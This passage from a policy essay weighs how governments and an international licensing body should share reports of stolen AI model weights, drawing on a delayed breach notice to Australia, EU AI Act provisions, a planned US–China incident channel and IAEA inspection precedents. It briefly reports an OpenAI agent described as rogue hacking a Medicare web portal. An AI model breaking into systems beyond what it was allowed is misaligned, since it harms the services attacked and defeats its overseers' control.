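| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 4 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If OpenAI had been required to send a first notice within 24 hours of documenting the break-in, Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks sooner.

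Australia caused the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency then wanted to confirm the flaw before telling others. The agency rated the impact as low, so the slow escalation may have been reasonable in this case. But a notice about stolen weights should go to a named office with someone on duty at all hours.

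Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical staff instead of ministers. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its training models in real time, and it told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

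Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. Once warned, Services Australia could search its own logs, but a government that hears of a stolen model cannot do the same because the break-in happened on a foreign company's network.

The documents also show that a minister's staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An international licence should specify in advance who makes the public announcement and how long another government can delay it.

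### Existing channels for AI incidents

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information, including reports, with regulators in other countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena note that the European AI Office will soon receive information that could help protect the United States, and they want the US and its close allies to share selected reports.

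An agreement of this kind could fill a gap in the American state laws, which do not require developers to report a theft of weights that has harmed nobody. The European code does require its signatories to report such a theft, so the US government could learn of a theft in California from the EU's AI Office. However, Article 78(5) only permits sharing, so the agreement would have to specify which reports the AI Office must pass on and how quickly.

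US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026, in talks that did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also agreed on a wider dialogue, to meet by November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

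There has been little public evidence of progress since then. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described plans for a direct channel for reporting serious incidents but did not say whether it was working. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place.

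It is also unclear whether the channel would cover stolen weights. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and whether a stolen model would count. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described incidents in ways that would exclude a quiet theft until someone used the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would repeat the weakness of California's injury condition. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

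Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Without such a federal duty, the US government might have no reports to share with China.

A smaller group of friendly countries would share details more easily. In November the United States and nine partners, including Australia, Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting AI technology whose theft would give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The signatories plan joint working groups, including one on AI security. China objected to forming "small circles" in AI. Countries outside the group would still be exposed to any model stolen from inside it.

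### Three ways to report

An international licence could require the home government to send a full report at once, a full report after a delay, or a short notice without the technical details.

Suppose a developer reports a theft to its government on day 1. The intruder used a flaw in common software, and other developers will need until day 40 to repair it. The delayed report is due on day 90.

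| Design | What the body receives | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Everything known, on day 2 | Experts in every member country can help immediately | Members learn the method 38 days before other developers are safe from it |
| Delayed report | Everything known, on day 90 | Developers have repaired the flaw | Other countries have no warning for three months |
| Bare notice | Basic facts on day 2, with the details available for inspection at home | An early warning that reveals little if it leaks | The body depends on the home government to keep an honest file |

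The notice could say whether the theft is confirmed or suspected, roughly when it happened, whether the thief can decrypt the weights, and which dangerous capabilities the model has shown in tests. It should also give a contact. Other governments can prepare hospitals or laboratories without knowing how the break-in was done.

Other developers need protection against the method, but this doesn't require a report to every government. If the theft exploited a software flaw, the home government can tell the software's maker, which can send a patch to all its customers without mentioning the theft. If the theft relied on a bribed employee or a badly designed approval process, a patch wouldn't help, but the body could send developers general advice, such as requiring a second person to approve exports.

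The body would still have to find out whether its security conditions had failed. INFCIRC/153 offers a precedent. It lets IAEA inspectors examine design information about nuclear plants on a state's premises, instead of taking a copy away, if the state considers the information especially sensitive. Inspectors could read the file on a theft in the same way, then tell the body whether an approved control had failed, the developer had stopped using it, or the evidence was inconclusive.

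### When a member state is the suspected thief

Suppose the home government suspects another member, country B. Under the full-report design, B would learn what investigators knew while it could still destroy evidence. The home government could ask the body to leave B off the distribution list, but B would probably notice and conclude that it was a suspect. Governments would foresee this and write vague reports, so the full-report design might yield less information than its name suggests.

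A delay would protect the early investigation, but evidence about B might stay sensitive for years. If the home government could wait until that evidence was safe to share, it might never report. The government would therefore need a fixed deadline and permission to leave out the suspect's name. Even then, the other members would go three months without a warning. That might do little harm if B wanted the model only for its own research, but it would do much more if B passed the weights to an armed group.

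A bare notice works better here because every member can receive the same text. B would learn that someone had noticed the theft, but not whether anyone suspected B. If even this notice would ruin a surveillance operation, the head of the body could read the reasons on the home government's premises and then allow a delay of up to two weeks. The home government could tell trusted allies more through separate agreements.

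The inspectors also come from member states. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but states should object in advance, because a victim that rejected B's citizens just after a theft would reveal that it suspected B. B could reject the victim's citizens in the same way.

If members of the international body could vote to suspend a developer after a theft, a member that stole a model could then help to stop the victim from training its next one. The national authority should therefore decide whether training must halt, and the international body should change its security conditions only for all licensees at once. The home government could still favour its own company, but inspectors could report that the government had ignored a failed control.

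None of the designs works if the home government conceals the theft. The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate, but when it did so in North Korea in 1993, the government refused. For stolen weights, the body might not know there was anything to inspect. A treaty could let a licensee's employees report a theft directly to the body if their government had not done so by the deadline. Governments would probably resist because an employee's report might contain state secrets. The report would therefore have to be as short as the official notice.
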